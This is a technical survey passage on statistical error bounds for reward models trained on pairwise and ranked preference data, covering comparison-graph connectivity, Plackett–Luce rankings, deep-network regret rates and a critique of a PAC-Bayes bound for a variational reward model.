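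For any connected graph, the squared error in the A-norm is of order n/N, and no method can improve on that order. The shape of the graph matters when the goal is to get every item's score right, including the differences between items that nobody compared. The sum of squared errors over the items is then at most a constant times

n/(λ₂N),

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. It is small when the graph has a bottleneck, and it can never exceed 2/(n − 1), so the best possible order is n²/N.

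The table shows the effect for 100 equally good items, with 100,000 comparisons spread evenly over the edges of each graph. The errors are root mean squares calculated from the large-sample formula for the Bradley–Terry model.

| Comparison graph | Error in score differences, compared pairs | Error in score differences, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Star: one item with all the others | 0.063 | 0.089 |
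| Two groups of 50, joined by one pair | 0.063 | 0.24 |
| Ring | 0.063 | 0.26 |
| Path | 0.063 | 0.37 |

An error of 0.37 turns a true 50% chance of winning into a prediction of 59%. On a path, the estimated difference between the two end items is the sum of 99 noisy differences, while in a star any two items are at most two steps apart.

This almost reverses the conclusion from the dependency graph. If people compare each pair once, the star has an effective sample size N/χ of 1, and the path has 49.5, close to the maximum of 50. The two results differ because Shah and colleagues hold the items fixed and allow each its own score, so the shared item serves as a common reference point.

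They recommend choosing comparisons that form a sparse graph without bottlenecks, known as an expander. This achieves the same order of error as comparing all pairs, but the number of distinct pairs needed is only proportional to n. Asking people to pick the best of several items instead of the better of two changes the constants but not the rate.

Preference data that compare only responses to the same prompt form a separate graph for every prompt, so λ₂ is zero. Score differences within a prompt can still be estimated, and they are all the reward model needs there. But a model with one free score per response cannot score responses to a new prompt. Scoring responses by their features solves both problems, because the same weights apply to all prompts.

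### One ranking of K responses

The fixed-prompt bound requires independent labels, which a single annotator's ranking of K responses does not provide. Zhu and colleagues model such a ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. The annotator picks the best response first, choosing each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The second choice follows the same rule among the remaining responses, and so on. With a₁, …, a_K for the responses from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

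Π exp(r(x, aⱼ)) / [exp(r(x, aⱼ)) + … + exp(r(x, a_K))], with the product over j = 1, …, K.

The full estimator fits the weights by maximizing the likelihood of the rankings. The split estimator breaks each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss over all of them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Splitting treats dependent labels as independent, but it does not bias the estimate in large samples. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that one response ranks above another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, so the gradient of the split loss still averages to zero at w₀.

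For m rankings, Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the split estimator in the A-norm by a constant times

√((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²m)),

where A now averages uuᵀ over all pairs in all rankings. This is one of the few results here that treat a prompt's whole set of responses as a single observation. Shared prompts do not violate its assumptions, but the sample size is the number of prompts. The rate is √(d/m), and a larger K does not improve it.

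The bound for the full estimator is even worse, with an extra factor of K², which is 81 for nine responses. The paper attributes this to a loose proof. Its large-sample theorem supports that explanation, since both estimators are approximately normal around w₀ and the full one has the smaller variance, as maximum likelihood generally does when the model is correct.

When an annotator ranks K equally good responses by repeatedly choosing the best of those remaining, the information in a choice among j responses is proportional to the variance of their features. On average, that variance is 1 − 1/j times the sample variance of the whole set. Summing these factors over all the choices gives K − H_K, where H_K = 1 + ½ + … + 1/K, compared with ½ for a single pair. A ranking therefore carries as much information as 2(K − H_K) independent comparisons, which is 3.8 for four responses and 12.3 for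 nine. Splitting the ranking into pairs reduces these figures to 3.6 and 10.8. The share lost grows with K but never exceeds a quarter.

The full estimator also had the smaller error in the paper's simulations, which used three random features and up to 500 rankings of four or nine responses. The gap was larger with nine responses. But the full estimator relies more heavily on the Plackett–Luce model, because the split estimator only needs the pairwise probabilities to be right.

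A small error in the A-norm does not guarantee that a reward model will choose good responses, which is usually what a developer wants it for. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the data contain. This happens because the estimator can greatly overestimate the scores of responses that rarely occur in the training comparisons.

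Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging each way of choosing responses by its lowest expected score over the weight vectors that are plausible under the bound on ŵ − w₀. The loss in true reward is then at most the error bound times a coverage factor, which is large if the training comparisons hardly vary in the direction of the best responses' features. New prompts affect the guarantee through this factor. Drawing them at random adds no further error, because the method assumes that the distribution of prompts is known and takes the expectation over it.

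### From training comparisons to test comparisons

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend coverage to any class of reward models. They compare two models f and g using a ratio. The numerator is the mean squared gap between the score differences that f and g predict on the training comparisons. The denominator is the variance of f − g across test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The connectivity λ is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of models in the class. A low λ means that two models can agree on the training comparisons and still rank test responses differently. When each item has its own free score, λ is equivalent to the eigenvalue λ₂ of Shah and colleagues. For linear models, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

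If the true score is in the class and no score exceeds B in size, the mean squared error of score differences on test pairs is at most a constant times

(1/(λγ)) · (Rad + M_B√(ln(2/δ)/N)),

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the score differences on the training sample, M_B depends only on B, and γ is the curvature from before with M = 2B. This covers new prompts and nonlinear models. The price is a slower rate, since the squared error falls at best as 1/√N, compared with 1/N in the linear bound.

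The learned model can misorder a test pair whose true score difference is k or more only if its error on that difference is at least k. By Markov's inequality, accuracy is therefore at least the share of such pairs minus a term proportional to 1/(k²λ). Larger margins between responses and higher connectivity both raise this bound.

The theorem assumes N independent triples of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Triples can share prompts and still meet this assumption if each triple's prompt is drawn independently, as in the paper's synthetic experiments, which use 16 prompts for up to 131,072 triples. The guarantee then applies to those same 16 prompts. If a developer instead draws m prompts from a large population and forms several comparisons for each, the triples are dependent, and the argument for prompt blocks replaces N with m.

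Pukdee and colleagues also find that the Bradley–Terry model is correct if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate distributions. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the preferred distribution to its probability under the rejected one. Editing a bad response to produce the good one breaks this independence and may break the model too. If the model does not hold, training approaches the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the true ones on the kinds of pairs in the training data. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, the average error of the predicted probabilities was 0.028 when Bradley–Terry held and 0.066 when it did not.

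To test their theory on real data, they trained linear heads on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets. They tested all the models on the same UltraFeedback test set, which the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had relabeled. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard errors for the accuracy.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
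|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% ± 0.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% ± 0.5 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% ± 0.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% ± 0.1 |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, while the test set covers general instructions. The paper attributes the two datasets' lower accuracy to their low connectivity, and UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to larger margins.

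Four data sets provide little evidence for separating two causes. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but was no less accurate, and UltraFeedback also has the advantage of coming from the same source as the test set. Accuracy here also means agreement with another reward model, not with people. The bound gives no guarantee at this sample size. For UltraFeedback, an average margin of 11 makes 1/γ at least 60,000. With k = 11, δ = 5% and all unspecified constants set to 1, the bound subtracts over 10,000 from the accuracy. Connectivity is therefore useful at most for comparing data sets.

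### Deep networks and clear preferences

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, replace the linear score with a deep ReLU network. They evaluate it by its regret, the expected loss in true reward from choosing the response with the highest estimated score for a new prompt instead of the best response.

A model with inaccurate scores can still choose well if the best response is clearly better than the rest. The paper's margin condition makes this precise. For any other response, the share of prompts on which the best one wins with a probability of at most ½ + t must not exceed

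c · t^(α/(1−α)).

With α = ½, for example, at most a fraction ct of prompts have near-ties within t of even odds. These near-ties disappear as α approaches 1.

Let e² be the mean squared error of the estimated scores, summed over the possible responses. Luo and colleagues show that the regret is at most of order (e²)^(1/(3−2α)), and of order (e²)^(1/3) without the condition. If the true reward has β derivatives and d inputs, e² is of order N^(−β/(d+2β)), apart from logarithms, which leads to a regret of order

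N^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2α))).

The dependence on α can be improved. The regret from a wrong choice is at most √2 times the error of the scores on that prompt, so the overall regret is at most √2 · e even without a margin condition. For small e, this is better than (e²)^(1/3). With the condition, wrong choices with regret at most t add at most about t · t^(α/(1−α)) to the overall regret, and those with larger regret add at most 2e²/t. The best t gives an overall regret of order (e²)^(1/(2−α)), the same kind of exponent as in the fast rates of Clémençon and colleagues. For d = 10, β = 2 and α = ½, halving the regret takes about 1,450 times as much data by this argument and 16,384 times as much by the published rate.

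The rate for e² is slow too. Its exponent is half the one Zhou and colleagues obtained for networks with the squared loss, and is practically zero for embeddings with thousands of dimensions. The theorem also requires networks unlike any that developers train. For a million comparisons, d = 10 and β = 2, the network has about 289,000 layers, each about a million units wide. Training must also find the exact maximum of the likelihood, which stability bounds for gradient descent do not require.

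The theorem assumes that the prompt is drawn separately for each of the N comparisons. If each prompt has several comparisons, m can again replace N, because the proof bounds the largest gap between empirical and population risk over all networks.

The condition on the comparison graph is a harder problem. The theorem assumes that every prompt has the same finite set of possible responses, and that the graph of comparisons between them has a λ₂ above a positive constant. Language models write different responses to nearly every prompt, so almost no two comparisons would involve the same response. One could define the options as "the answer from chatbot 1", "the answer from chatbot 2" and so on, but the network would then learn which chatbot suits a prompt without taking the text of the answers as input.

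The paper's simulations used two options and 16,384 training comparisons. Regret fell and then rose as the networks became larger, and it stayed close to its minimum over a wide range of sizes. It also rose as the experimenters replaced more of the win probabilities with values between 40% and 60%, which is what the margin condition would suggest.

How well a deep reward model generalizes depends on more than size and sampling. Direct preference optimization trains a language model whose own probabilities define the rewards. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that such rewards often generalize worse than those from a separate linear head, even with the same data, loss and initial network.

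### A PAC-Bayes bound that stays above one half

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, propose a reward model with random intermediate variables. One network takes the prompt and produces a distribution over the importance of goals such as safety and helpfulness. Another takes the prompt and a response and produces a distribution over features such as coherence. The score depends on a random draw from each. Fixed prior distributions for these variables act as a penalty during training.

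Their theorem assumes N independent triples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rate of misordered new pairs is at most

R̂ + √((D + ln(1/δ) + (5/2)ln N + 8)/(2N − 1)).

Here R̂ is the error rate on the training pairs, and D is the sum, over all training triples, of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the networks' distributions and the priors. The paper concludes that the penalty is small for large samples and that the bound is tighter than for an ordinary reward model.

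But D is a sum over N triples, so it normally grows in proportion to N. If the divergence averages 0.5 per triple, the penalty approaches 0.5 as N grows and never falls below it. A penalty of 0.1 would require an average divergence of at most 0.02 per triple.

The right-hand side can never fall below one half. If the variables came from the priors, the two responses in a pair would have features from the same distribution, and the model would misorder the pair at least half the time. By Pinsker's inequality, moving from the priors to the networks' distributions can lower the error on a triple with divergence D_i by at most √(D_i/2). Averaged over the training set, R̂ is therefore at least ½ − √(D/(2N)), and the penalty is at least as large as the reduction below one half. The theorem cannot show that any such model is better than random guessing, however large the data set, so the claim of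 better generalization rests entirely on the paper's experiments.

Shared prompts would violate the theorem's assumption as well, and Liu and colleagues train on UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each instruction.

A PAC-Bayes bound can handle such data if the prior and the learned distribution are over the model's weights rather than over variables for each example. The bound of Ralaivola and colleagues is of this kind. When prompt blocks are of equal size, its effective sample size N/χ equals the number of prompts, m. With 33,000 prompts, a divergence of 100, a training error of 25% and δ = 5%, it limits the average error on new prompts to 28.7% for models drawn from the learned distribution.
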